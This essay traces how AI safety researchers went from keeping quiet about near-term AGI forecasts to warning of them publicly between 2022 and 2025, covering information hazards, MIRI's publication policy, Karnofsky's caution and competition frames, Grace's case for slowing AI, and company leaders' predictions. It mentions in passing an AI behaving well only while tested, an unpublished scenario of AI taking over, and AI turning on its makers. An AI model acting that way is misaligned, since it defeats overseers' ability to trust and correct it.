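# How the AI safety community went from keeping quiet about near-term AGI to warning of it openly, 2022–2025

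## Why did people who expected AGI soon keep quiet about it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does roughly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Since the early 2000s, a small community of researchers, writers and donors has worried that humans could lose control of AGI, or of superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Until about 2022, many members of this community who thought AGI was near avoided publicizing that view because they feared it would draw money, talent and governments into a race to build AGI. This restraint weakened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the heads of AI companies began to predict AGI themselves. By 2025, members of the community were publishing long warnings that included dates, for very large audiences.

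A person's timeline is an estimate of when AGI, or some milestone like it, will arrive. Careful forecasters give a spread of probabilities over many years. People summarise the spread by its mode, the most likely year, or by its median, the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The median can fall years after the mode, because the spread usually has a long tail of late dates. Someone with a short timeline expects AGI within roughly ten years, though by 2025 the phrase often meant within five.

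Forecasters also differ on what event they are predicting. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a median of 2050 for "transformative AI", which she defined as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, at 20–30% a year instead of 2–3%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, reopened the argument about such forecasts in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). A commenter on that post guessed that Cotra's date would have been more like 2056 if she had defined the event as an AI able to kill everyone and then run the economy by itself.

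### A small community with an unwritten rule

Around 2020 the AI safety community consisted of a handful of research groups, a few funders and some internet forums. The groups included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, both in Berkeley; the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; and safety teams inside OpenAI and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk were key funders, according to the wiki *Timeline of AI safety*. Members argued on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. A press estimate for 2020 put the number of people working full time on technical AI safety worldwide at about 50.

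The norm against talking up short timelines was informal, since a group of fifty people did not need a written policy. It left few documents, so the evidence for it is mostly what participants remember.

In 2019 a LessWrong user wrote that people close to the research had become quiet about near-term AGI around the time of the Future of Life Institute's second AI conference, in early 2017. According to the user, they let it be known that they were very worried but rarely explained why, and many expressly advised against sharing information about timelines. The user was referring to people at Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Another writer on the forum reported that year that a well-regarded person in the field had discouraged public writing on the technical arguments, for fear that getting people to think them through might bring AGI closer.

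A more specific recollection appeared in a comment under Yudkowsky's 2025 post. The commenter recalled attending a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They thought that openness would persuade other people that AI was important to get involved in, without persuading them that the risk was high. The commenter gave no names and was writing seven years later, when the same reasoning was already in print and could have influenced the memory. The comment is weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy itself believed, but better evidence that the reasoning circulated in private before 2020, because the 2019 accounts fit it.

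Some of what looks like reticence had more ordinary causes. Open Philanthropy published a long report on how fast AI might improve itself about two months after ChatGPT appeared. Someone who worked on the model behind the report said in a comment that the basic argument existed by December 2021 and that the following year went into new features, feedback and robustness checks, which suggests that Open Philanthropy was not simply withholding the conclusion. Yudkowsky's dislike of trading timelines was also unrelated to concerns about an AI race. He thought the numbers were worthless and compared them to astrological signs.

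### What the secrecy was meant to prevent

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information need not be detailed. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as that fission could power a bomb, which may be enough to guide a capable developer. An attention hazard comes from merely drawing attention to an idea, even one that anybody can already look up, because this narrows the vast number of avenues that someone who wants to do harm would otherwise have to search.

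AGI was an unusual information hazard. The idea itself was familiar from science fiction, but few outsiders knew that some of the people who had studied the question longest expected AGI within a decade or two. Bostrom's examples of information hazards mostly involve an adversary, but spreading this expectation could do harm even if nobody intended any. An investor or minister who simply wanted to win could contribute to race dynamics, in which companies or states build faster and take less care because a rival might get there first.

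Bostrom also noted that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea tend to backfire, because secrecy suggests that there is something worth finding. He added that serious academics may protect their reputations by avoiding a subject that attracts crackpots. This second point suggests that some people may have kept quiet to protect their reputations rather than to prevent harm. In the 2010s, saying that human-level AI was ten years away sounded strange, and a student who hoped to work in government had career reasons not to say it.

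MIRI turned one version of the concern into formal policy. In its *2018 Update*, published that November, it announced that most of its results would stay internal unless staff expressly decided to release them, usually because they foresaw a particular safety benefit. MIRI was working on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and it could not tell whether its insights would also help people build stronger AI. If they were like interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of rounding errors that makes a calculation more trustworthy but never faster, MIRI wanted to spread them widely. But they might instead be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself but helped people invent the machine learning that can. Since nobody could tell in advance which kind a new idea would be, MIRI chose to delay publication, possibly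 for a very long time. It had also found that researchers shied away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and that they thought more freely in closed retreats where everyone knew that the ideas would stay private.

This policy restricted the sharing of research ideas but left people free to discuss timelines. MIRI wrote in the same document that many of its staff considered short timelines at least plausible and that they disagreed with one another. It also argued that the danger of alignment insights speeding up AI is smaller if timelines are short, because a field already close to AGI has little time left to use them. On this count, someone who expects AGI very soon has less reason to hide ideas than someone who expects it in thirty years, which fits poorly with the wider norm.

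### The 2019 argument about hidden reasons

In the 2019 forum discussions about whether keeping quiet was wise, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, defended discretion by analogy with nuclear weapons. An open debate among physicists about whether a bomb was possible would have had downsides. By the same reasoning, if a researcher expects AGI soon because technology X and technology Y seem likely to work together, explaining that timeline makes it more likely that someone will combine them.

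One reply was that people could publish their probabilities and any reasoning based on general considerations, and keep only the technical part secret. But others can infer the reasons from the conclusions. The MIRI employee's example was the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified with plainly implausible savings. Soviet planners inferred that it must have some secret use and built a copy to be ready for it. There was no secret use, but if there had been, the Soviets might well have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they did not.

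The critics, however, complained that the community was asking people to rearrange their lives for reasons it would not show them. Some members had written that timelines might become so short that saving for retirement would be pointless and having children perhaps irresponsible. The user who remembered the silence compared this to a herd running from a jaguar. Most of the animals never see the jaguar and run because the others do, which is usually sensible. But in this herd, when anyone asked the leaders why they thought a jaguar was coming, they would not say. A belief can spread this way through a whole community even if only a few people have checked it. The user suspected that the people keeping quiet had given little thought to the drawbacks of secrecy, but admitted that the secrecy made it impossible to tell.

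A harsher critic thought these secret forecasts might be a kind of fraud. If an organisation says that AGI will probably arrive within 20 years, but that it must keep its reasons secret because they would help others build AGI sooner, nobody can disprove its claim. Predicting that AGI is near also attracts funding, and the critic compared this to the American "missile gap" of the Cold War, a false alarm about Soviet strength that was used to justify building more weapons.

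The view of AI behind this complaint has aged badly, because outsiders turned out to be far too cautious. According to a comment under Yudkowsky's post, skilled forecasters in 2022 expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra's 2020 report had forecast billion-dollar runs by 2025. But the complaint was fair about method. A reader in 2019 could not tell whether a secret was well founded or self-serving, even though the people keeping secrets turned out to be closer to the truth.

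### Karnofsky's account of how a warning goes wrong

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest statement of the case for restraint. He published it on his blog, Cold Takes, in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (January 2023). ChatGPT was two months old, but the argument does not depend on it and was evidently older. It goes like this:

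- A speaker wants a friend to care about the risks of AI and has two points to make: (a) AI could become enormously powerful within our lifetimes, and (b) building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous.
- The friend will not care about (b) without believing some version of (a). So the speaker begins with (a).
- But (a) is easier to understand than (b). The friend accepts (a) and has not yet taken in (b).
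- The friend decides that the people or countries they like had better build it first, and runs off to help.

Given only (a), the friend could reasonably want the right people to reach AGI first.

Karnofsky called the two reactions the caution frame and the competition frame. People in the caution frame worry that a rush to build powerful AI could ruin everyone, either because AI systems form dangerous goals of their own or because humans scramble to seize power and make their own values permanent. They want rival powers to trust each other more, and governments and investors to put less money into AI. People in the competition frame focus on who will be making the decisions when powerful AI arrives, so they want to speed up the companies and countries they consider responsible. The two groups therefore often favour opposite actions. Karnofsky said he felt drawn to both frames, but he expected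 the competition frame to attract more people than it deserved.

He worried most about people in and around governments, especially national security communities. He thought their culture was preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and had little interest in dangers that threaten the whole world, such as pandemics. If they were told that AI is dangerous, they might well take it to mean that AI is a weapon.

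Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like the story happen in "multiple significant instances", but that he should not give examples. It is a little uncomfortable that the most carefully argued case for discretion rests on confidential evidence, which readers must take on trust.

He did not conclude that people should say nothing, but he thought two kinds of message were risky to spread "in isolation", meaning without a serious effort to explain the rest. The first stresses that powerful AI is important and perhaps imminent, and the second stresses that AI is dangerous without explaining how. Calling AI dangerous suggests that it is powerful, so the second kind can start the same race as the first. People with a poor grasp of the danger may also relax too early, when some easily understood problem goes away. He thought that shouting "AI development should be illegal!" could do more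 harm than good, if only by making important ideas annoying.

The messages he wanted people to spread were harder to put briefly. The main one was that AI might turn on the people who build it, which is a reason not to rush to build it before one's rivals do. He also wanted audiences to understand that an AI system could behave well only because it was being tested, so reassuring results might mislead, and that developers should have to show a system is safe before they deploy it. He recommended patient conversation with people who already listen to the speaker rather than "viral blasts".

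Karnofsky had already faced this problem when he argued in an earlier series of posts that this century could be the most important in history. He explained in a footnote how he had tried to limit the harm. He put "century" in the title because that time frame would be less exciting to the people who worried him. He also raised the danger of misaligned AI before discussing how soon AI might come, and he accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them. He did not claim to have judged every trade-off correctly.

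The argument assumes that the friend would not otherwise hear (a), an assumption Karnofsky did not examine at length. If someone else tells the friend (a), staying quiet no longer protects them from hearing only half the message.

### Dates, reasons and slowing down

"Keeping quiet" covers three different things, and people could give up one while holding on to the others:

- Silence about dates: not saying, or not saying loudly, that AGI may be near. The fear is that attention starts a race. The speakers at the 2018 talk kept this silence.
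- Silence about technical reasons: not explaining which methods might lead to AGI, or why one expects them to work. The fear is that the explanation serves as a recipe. MIRI's policy is a broad version of it, covering insights of any kind that might help.
- Silence about slowing down: not arguing in public that companies or governments should build AI more slowly, or stop. Here the worry has more to do with seeming extreme and with alienating the people who build AI.

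Cotra ended the silence about dates in 2020, though the date given was not especially near. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, criticised the silence about slowing AI down in an essay of December 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, gave both dates and reasons at great length in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), and concluded that the United States had to win. Karnofsky had mixed views on slowing down. In the post where he warned against calls for a ban, he also wrote that he would by default favour slowing everything down if that were possible.

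Keeping quiet also did harm, and not only to the people who did it. Within the community, researchers who never publish a forecast never find out where it is wrong, and their colleagues waste effort reconstructing it. Cotra's 2050 forecast became an easy target because she had written it down. Silence harmed the public more. Karnofsky conceded that "AI could be a huge deal, and soon" is something of a prerequisite for understanding the subject at all, and everything on his list of good messages presupposes it. People who haven't heard that message can't be cautious about the possibility, and are in no position to ask for safety rules or make their own plans.

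One of the 2019 commenters observed that a firm like DeepMind has a natural incentive to obscure its progress and to be the sole judge of what is about to happen. DeepMind asked visitors to sign non-disclosure agreements, and its employees needed permission to blog about AI. If independent people who expected AGI soon would not discuss it, the public would learn how near it was from the firms building it, at a time and in a form that suited them.

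## Had the silence begun to break before ChatGPT?

Cotra's 2020 report had given a public estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, but it was long and technical, and its median was thirty years away. In the summer of 2021, two people who knew the arguments for keeping quiet began writing about advanced AI for readers who were unlikely to read such a report.

### Two forecasts from the summer of 2021

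In his *"Most important century"* series, which began on 30 June 2021, Karnofsky argued that AI able to automate scientific and technological work could arrive within decades and determine the shape of civilisation for a very long time. He put the chance of such "transformative AI" at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

Karnofsky explained his motives to Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a 2021 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*. Open Philanthropy was deciding where to direct large amounts of money and talent based on a belief it had never properly explained in public. The reasoning was in conversations, on whiteboards and in Google Docs, where sceptics could not examine it, and he called this "very unhealthy". The critics of 2019 had made much the same complaint. His staff had begun to address the problem by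 publishing technical reports, including Cotra's, but outsiders could not easily see how the reports fitted together. He also had a practical motive. Open Philanthropy had more money for this work than promising people to give it to, because so few shared its view of the world.

Karnofsky's "biggest hesitation" was that readers would want to act before anybody knew which actions helped. For example, a reader might conclude that AI must arrive as soon as possible so that it happens in the United States instead of China. He said that rush could be exactly how the whole thing spins out of control. So he built cautions into the series. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a Cold Takes post of September 2021, he set out the caution and competition frames, sixteen months before his essay on spreading messages. He expected the competition frame to attract too many people because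 beating a rival is more stirring than avoiding a shared mistake, and because speeding up a favoured company is exciting and pays well. In the last post, *Call to Vigilance*, he asked readers to put themselves in a position to act later instead of rushing to "do something".

Karnofsky gave dates freely in the series but was more guarded about slowing down. He did list discouraging governments and investors from pouring money into AI among the measures that appeal to people in the caution frame. In the interview, he floated a norm or rule against building really huge models until the builders could give certain assurances, but he said the idea needed a lot more work.

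Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published a much more concrete forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, on 6 August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the earlier ones had happened as he described. In his 2026, AI assistants do paid work and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, but the world economy grows no faster than before. Kokotajlo had meant to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc."

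Kokotajlo put a year at the head of every section of *What 2026 looks like*, but he kept his own AGI timeline private. In a review of the essay that he added after ChatGPT appeared, he disclosed that his median when he wrote it was about 2029. He had also left out his unfinished draft for 2027, in which AI systems take over the world. He had noticed that readers who expected AGI in twenty years or more were agreeing with the published chapters without seeing where they led.

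He has given two explanations for leaving out the ending. In the review he said that he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about, and wanted to get the rest online first. In April 2025, in an introduction that a forum user, Manuel, reposted, he said he had "chickened out". He didn't mention a fear of starting a race in either explanation, so the missing ending is poor evidence for the norm of reticence. It looks more like ordinary reluctance to publish something that sounds mad under one's own name.

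Kokotajlo was more open about his technical reasons than the MIRI employee of 2019 would have wanted. He predicted that developers would combine large language models with the methods behind game-playing AI, and that this would produce useful agents. There is no sign that any company needed his prediction to try this. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had only reasoned about the obvious next steps, and that companies trained their agents on mathematics, coding and web research rather than on games.

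That interview also covered how the essay's predictions had turned out. Kokotajlo had foreseen training runs costing more than $100 million, the hype of 2023, a struggle between the US and China over chips (which came in 2022, two years earlier than in his story) and a shift around 2025 from making models bigger to letting them work longer before they answer. He was wrong to expect the chip shortage to ease in 2024, and largely wrong that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political territories. He underestimated the number of chatbot users, which had passed a billion. Readers in 2022 could not have known about this impressive record. They had only an unusually detailed story by someone who seemed to take it seriously.

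### Despair and a shorter estimate in 2022

Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for some twenty years when he published "Death with Dignity" as an announcement by MIRI on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or survive, and that people should therefore help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so raising the chance from one in a thousand to two in a thousand counts about as much as raising it from one third to one half. His own example was a project that doubles a chance of survival so small that it rounds to 0% both before and after. At the end, an imagined questioner asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, or rather that it is a preview of what he might need to say later, so that it would not come as a shock.

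"AGI Ruin", in June, dropped the joke and gave a long numbered list of reasons to expect the first powerful AGI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky set a low standard for success, saying he would accept a method with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He still gave no calendar year. Both posts also rejected the idea that persuasion could save the situation, in passages that Grace (2022) later quoted in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Yudkowsky wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both listened and backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He expected five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group gaining that ability. He argued that restraint by the leaders would only delay the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth.

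Yudkowsky was open about how bad he thought the odds were, but he kept his timelines to himself and treated a slowdown as nearly useless. His mood spread quickly. Within two weeks of the April post, one forum writer published a guide to "confronting doom", and another, in a post they later retracted, called on leaders of the effective altruism movement to pull the "short-timelines fire alarm". But few specialists were as certain as he was. Karnofsky had reported an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5%, some put it above 95%, and others gave almost every figure in between.

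In August 2022 Cotra published new timelines, moving her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She now gave it a probability of about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from about 15% two years earlier) and 60% by 2050. She changed her estimate partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative even if it lacked some other human skills. She also thought that developers might not need to train models on very long tasks, which would make training cheaper, and she had seen larger models keep improving without a clear failure.

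The forecaster's median had moved by ten years in two years, which raised the question of where it would be after another two. But because she had published the first estimate with its reasoning, readers could see which assumptions had changed, as they could not with the private forecasts of 2019.

### Whether to tell the public

These documents circulated among people who already followed the subject. In 2022, people on the forums openly argued about whether to address anyone else.

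One member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked why, if AI was the most pressing problem, newspapers and governments ignored it and strangers reacted as though the worry came from a film. Some replies gave a psychological explanation, that Ebola and Hiroshima give people a small example of a larger catastrophe, but uncontrollable AI had no such example. Others doubted that attention was desirable. One said that if people woke up to AI, they would by default race harder towards it. Another advised against promoting the issue beyond AI researchers until somebody had a detailed, realistic account of how making it political could help.

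An entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest argued the opposite. It said that only a few thousand people in the world cared about the risk, and that large reforms would fail without public support against companies with billions at stake. It opposed waiting until experts agreed on good policies, because enthusiasm for AI might become the dominant view first, especially as tools such as the image generator DALL-E 2 became popular. It also argued that people are easier to reach before they have an opinion than to persuade afterward. The entry proposed focus groups, pilot projects and gradual expansion, with a board of safety experts to rate policies so that the public would not rally behind useless ones. It listed the arms race among the dangers.

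Another group announced a research project on how to tell the public and decision-makers about misaligned AI. It planned meetings in Oxford in September and in Prague from 9 to 16 October 2022, and posted the plan partly so that nobody would duplicate the work. It had not decided whether to run a campaign. OpenAI released ChatGPT about six weeks after the Prague meeting was due to end.

The most considered objection came from someone who had taken part in earlier outreach and resented the suggestion that the community had never tried. Bostrom had written a book, appeared on popular podcasts and spoken to the British government, and Yudkowsky had given long interviews. The objector had once assumed that communicating the risk would help safety more than it helped anyone build AGI, but was no longer sure that it had. If outreach hastens dangerous AI, alignment researchers have less time, and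 the extra talent it attracts had not obviously made up for that. The objector also cited a campaign against autonomous weapons. Most alignment researchers the objector knew thought it had probably alienated the military without delaying anything.

This is the same worry Karnofsky had, but it is based on a record of actual attempts. It is also hard to test, because nobody could say how many of the people who founded or joined AI companies would have done so without the warnings.

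### Grace on the subject people avoided

Most of this argument concerned whether to talk about the danger, but Katja Grace asked why people who already believed in it so rarely considered slowing AI down. She published her essay on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, but it does not mention ChatGPT and grew out of many months of conversation. A reader who later reviewed it recalled seeing a draft around the middle of the year.

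She opened with a caricature of the discussion around her. In it, one group says that AI might kill everyone, so they should design a godlike AI of perfect goodness to prevent it. After fifteen years of work, they give up. When others ask whether they should perhaps try to stop people from building the dangerous AI, the first group replies that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and "we aren't delusional". She objected that people responded to huge difficulties in technical research with huge efforts, but treated difficulties in slowing down AI as a reason to drop the subject.

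Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had put part of the case against slowing AI down in writing in August 2022. He asked readers to imagine climate activists and oil companies as one friendly community, which roughly described AI safety researchers and AI developers. Grace summarised his argument in three points. First, campaigning in the United States would mostly slow the United States, and criticism would mostly discourage the more careful companies, so reckless developers would reach advanced AI first. Second, coordinating the whole world is extremely hard. Third, agitating for delay would betray the AI developers, whose friendship helps ensure their companies take safety seriously.

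To these she added other reasons she had met, and answered most of them:

| Reason for not trying to slow AI | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| Careless rivals will win the race | The situation may not be a race at all; in some of her simple payoff games the best move is to go slowly even against a rival who races |
| Coordination is impossible | People coordinate constantly through shared information, stigma and habit, without treaties |
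| Delay would buy only a few years | A year gives eight billion people another year to act, and politics and opinion can change fast, as they did in February 2020 |
| Regulators do not understand AI | Slowing a field down takes much less understanding than steering it well |
| Humanity would never build advanced AI | Delays usually end, and she found it hard to see why this one would not |
| Fast progress now is safer | Plausible, but the considerations could go either way |

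She also argued that restraint is common. American regulators stopped human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries barely pursue human cloning, without any treaty between them. Her wider list included nuclear power, geoengineering and recombinant DNA experiments, on which researchers in the field organised a moratorium themselves. These examples show that societies give up valuable technologies, but not that they would give up one that promises military and economic dominance. Grace counted nuclear weapons as a partial success for restraint, but they could as easily be counted as a failure.

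She thought people also had motives that they would be less willing to defend. Some hoped for a technological utopia in their own lifetimes and did not want to die just before it came. Some hated siding with the Luddites, or found building a mind too interesting to oppose. Opposing someone else's work is unpleasant, and the phrase "slow down AI" made people think of sabotage or terrorism when it could mean companies agreeing on when to pause. She agreed with another forum writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the topic, but she thought the taboo itself needed explaining and suspected that a fear of seeming uncooperative was part of the explanation.

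Her list left out the main argument for silence about dates, which was that telling people how powerful AI may become could make them want to build it, and she did not consider it elsewhere in the essay. She recommended using television, opinion pieces and science fiction to spread the message that AI was becoming seriously dangerous. A month later, Karnofsky published his warning about this kind of message. Her essay did not forecast when AGI would arrive.

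#### Cooperation with AI researchers

Much of the essay dealt with the charge of betrayal. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher she quoted, thought a push for regulation would fail and lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Yudkowsky had also worried about alienating the leading laboratories.

Grace replied that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and that many of them take the risk seriously. In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. She argued that asking them for more care is a way of cooperating with them, and denied that researchers had a moral right to endanger everyone else. If developers might retaliate, she wrote, safety people should say "we might get punished" instead of "we shouldn't defect", because the second phrase makes one side's ordinary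 interests sound dishonourable. Even if a campaign by the safety community would count as a betrayal, she added, people outside that community could run one.

This is a good answer to the moral charge. It is a weaker answer to the practical one, because a company that feels attacked can stop listening to its safety staff even if it has no right to be offended. She herself thought those friendships had achieved fairly little. She argued that if AI systems won't share their makers' values anyway, the good intentions of the people who switch them on matter little.

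#### Convincing the public

Grace could not remember ever having trouble discussing the risk with strangers, though many people in the community thought the argument too subtle for ordinary listeners. A makeup artist had ranted to her at length about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago had agreed with her enthusiastically and shown her the futurist book on his front seat. She suspected that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals who moved in circles close to the AI safety community, especially on Twitter. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others had convinced many people, including her, without writing an accessible case that took less than two hours to read. She also guessed, admitting she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown.

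Anecdotes like these are weak evidence, since people are polite to strangers, but a Swiss survey that circulated on the forum in 2022 points the same way. Among 1,245 members of the public, 48% feared at least a little that a superintelligence would emerge and robots would take power, compared with 25% of 327 leaders in business, administration, science and education. The question was leading, though, and when the survey asked about several risks of AI, only 12% of the public ranked smarter-than-human machines first. Grace had similarly conceded that most people might not need convincing that there was a problem, but that they did not consider it the most pressing one.

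She concluded that she could "go either way" on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was a good idea, and she mainly wanted people to think about it. She thanked Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, among others for discussion or encouragement.

### Did ChatGPT matter less than the arguments?

The order of events suggests that ChatGPT had little to do with changes of mind inside the community. Yudkowsky had given up on a technical solution by April 2022, Cotra had shortened her timeline by August, and the first drafts of the case for slowing down date from the same months. These views also gave people reason to speak openly. If alignment research will not finish in time, the most valuable thing to ask for is more time, and asking for it means speaking publicly. If AGI is close whatever anyone says, warning of it also carries less risk.

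Pessimism about the research was not enough to make people favor slowing AI. They also had to be reasonably hopeful about restraint, and Grace supplied arguments for that hope. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about politics too in 2022, and he used this to explain why persuading the leading companies would achieve almost nothing. A reviewer of Grace's essay thought there had been "a pretty large shift" in strategy around the time it appeared, with slowing AI becoming a much more common goal. Since ChatGPT had also just been released, we can't tell from the timing how much of the shift Grace caused.

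New products also helped shorten the estimates. Cotra was reacting partly to the progress of large models, and the contest entry that urged early outreach cited DALL-E 2. Kokotajlo's 2021 story had anticipated this mix of causes. In his imagined 2023, almost half of the AI risk community expects a point of no return by 2030, partly because of "various arguments percolating around" and partly because of the uncanny experience of talking to the new chatbots.

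Before ChatGPT, members of the AI safety community could publish predictions of when AGI would arrive, despair in public and, with some discomfort, discuss slowing AI development. They did so mostly on blogs and forums that outsiders seldom read, and the projects to reach a wider public were still being planned.

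## Once AI company leaders predicted AGI themselves, was there any reason left for silence?

In 2022, people in the AI safety community were still debating whether to tell the public about advanced AI. Within three months of ChatGPT's release, the companies building advanced AI had started telling the public themselves, and they had far larger audiences than any forum.

### What the company leaders said

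OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* appeared on 24 February 2023, a month after Karnofsky's essay on spreading messages. The company defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", admitted that progress could hit a wall, and gave no date. It promised to "operate as if these risks are existential" and wrote that it was important to share information about progress with the public. OpenAI made both of Karnofsky's points, that AI could be powerful and that it could be dangerous, but it also argued for continuing to build, on the grounds that people would adjust more safely to a series of stronger systems than to one sudden leap.

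Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more specific about superintelligence. He wrote in September 2024 that it might arrive in "a few thousand days". Fortune (2024) calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is nearly fourteen. In *Reflections* (2025), a January blog post, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but he gave no date, as VentureBeat (2025) noted. He did not say what that traditional understanding was, but TIME quoted OpenAI's older definition: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

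Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, described what he expected in more detail. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that he disliked the term AGI and preferred "powerful AI". He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote employee would, and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay was mostly about benefits, and only one heavily hedged sentence mentioned when powerful AI might arrive. He was blunter with governments in February 2025, warning in a statement on that month's AI summit in Paris, published by Anthropic, that "time is short" and that the country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030.

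Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI later. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps a dated list of such predictions, records him as saying it would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035. In June 2025 Hassabis still expected its great effects, including the colonisation of the galaxy, "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*).

By late 2026 the leaders disagreed about whether AGI was still in the future. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether this model qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). AGI had once been a contractual trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Brockman said that this no longer applied and called AGI a "mission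 concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

Seven weeks later, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) traces the prediction to an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. By AGI, he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He and Brockman can both be right, since Brockman hardly defined the term.

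Amodei kept his own definition of powerful AI, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he thought it could be one to two years away. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors, and he called for a slower pace. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain".

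The table converts these statements into calendar years.

| Date | Speaker | What would arrive | Years named or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI, from Lockwood | Superintelligence | Possibly by 2033 |
| September 2024 | Altman, from Fortune | Superintelligence | About 2030 to 2038, or later |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest, perhaps much later |
| February 2025 | Amodei, from Anthropic | Country of geniuses | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
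| Around early 2025 | Hassabis, from Lockwood | AGI | Starting between 2030 and 2035 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | Perhaps 2027 or 2028, very probably within a few years |
| September 2026 | Brockman, from Fried | AGI | Already here, in his personal view |
| October 2026 | Hassabis, from 24matins | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |

Dates like these would once have needed a long defence. In an April 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to justify a chance of more than 10% that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought that extremely advanced AI might be only 10 or 20 years away, while people with "long" ones saw no evidence that it would come within about 30. By 2025, Toner argued, even the long timelines had become short. Someone who kept quiet in 2018 about a fear of AGI in the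 2030s was hiding a later date than the one Amodei had given to governments by 2025.

### The argument that there was nothing left to hide

People who wanted to speak openly could now make a simple argument:

1. Talk of near AGI does harm by telling capable actors, such as companies, investors and states, that AGI is near and valuable.
2. Those actors already know this, and say so themselves.
3. Therefore one more voice adds almost no harm, and it may add a warning.

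Before he published AI 2027, Kokotajlo also changed his mind about how much rivals would learn from him. Karnofsky's reasoning is open to this argument because it assumed that the friend would not hear about powerful AI from anyone else.

Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, accepted something like the second premise very early. Altman sent him a draft of OpenAI's February 2023 statement, and Soares later published his comments on it. He wrote that he would not argue for hiding the fact that a small group of engineers was about to gamble with everyone's fate, but that this was "not a difficult fact for savvy people to learn from public information today". He did not conclude that anyone should spread the news. He asked whether Altman thought the field had an unmet duty to inform people, such as by dropping flyers in Papua New Guinea, and considered this a niche concern compared with the danger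 that everyone might die.

His reaction shows a problem with the argument. Telling people that AGI is near does little harm if they already know it, but it also does little good. A useful statement has to tell them something they don't know, such as why AI might turn on its makers. So the argument supports adding a warning to the companies' predictions more than it supports announcing another date for AGI.

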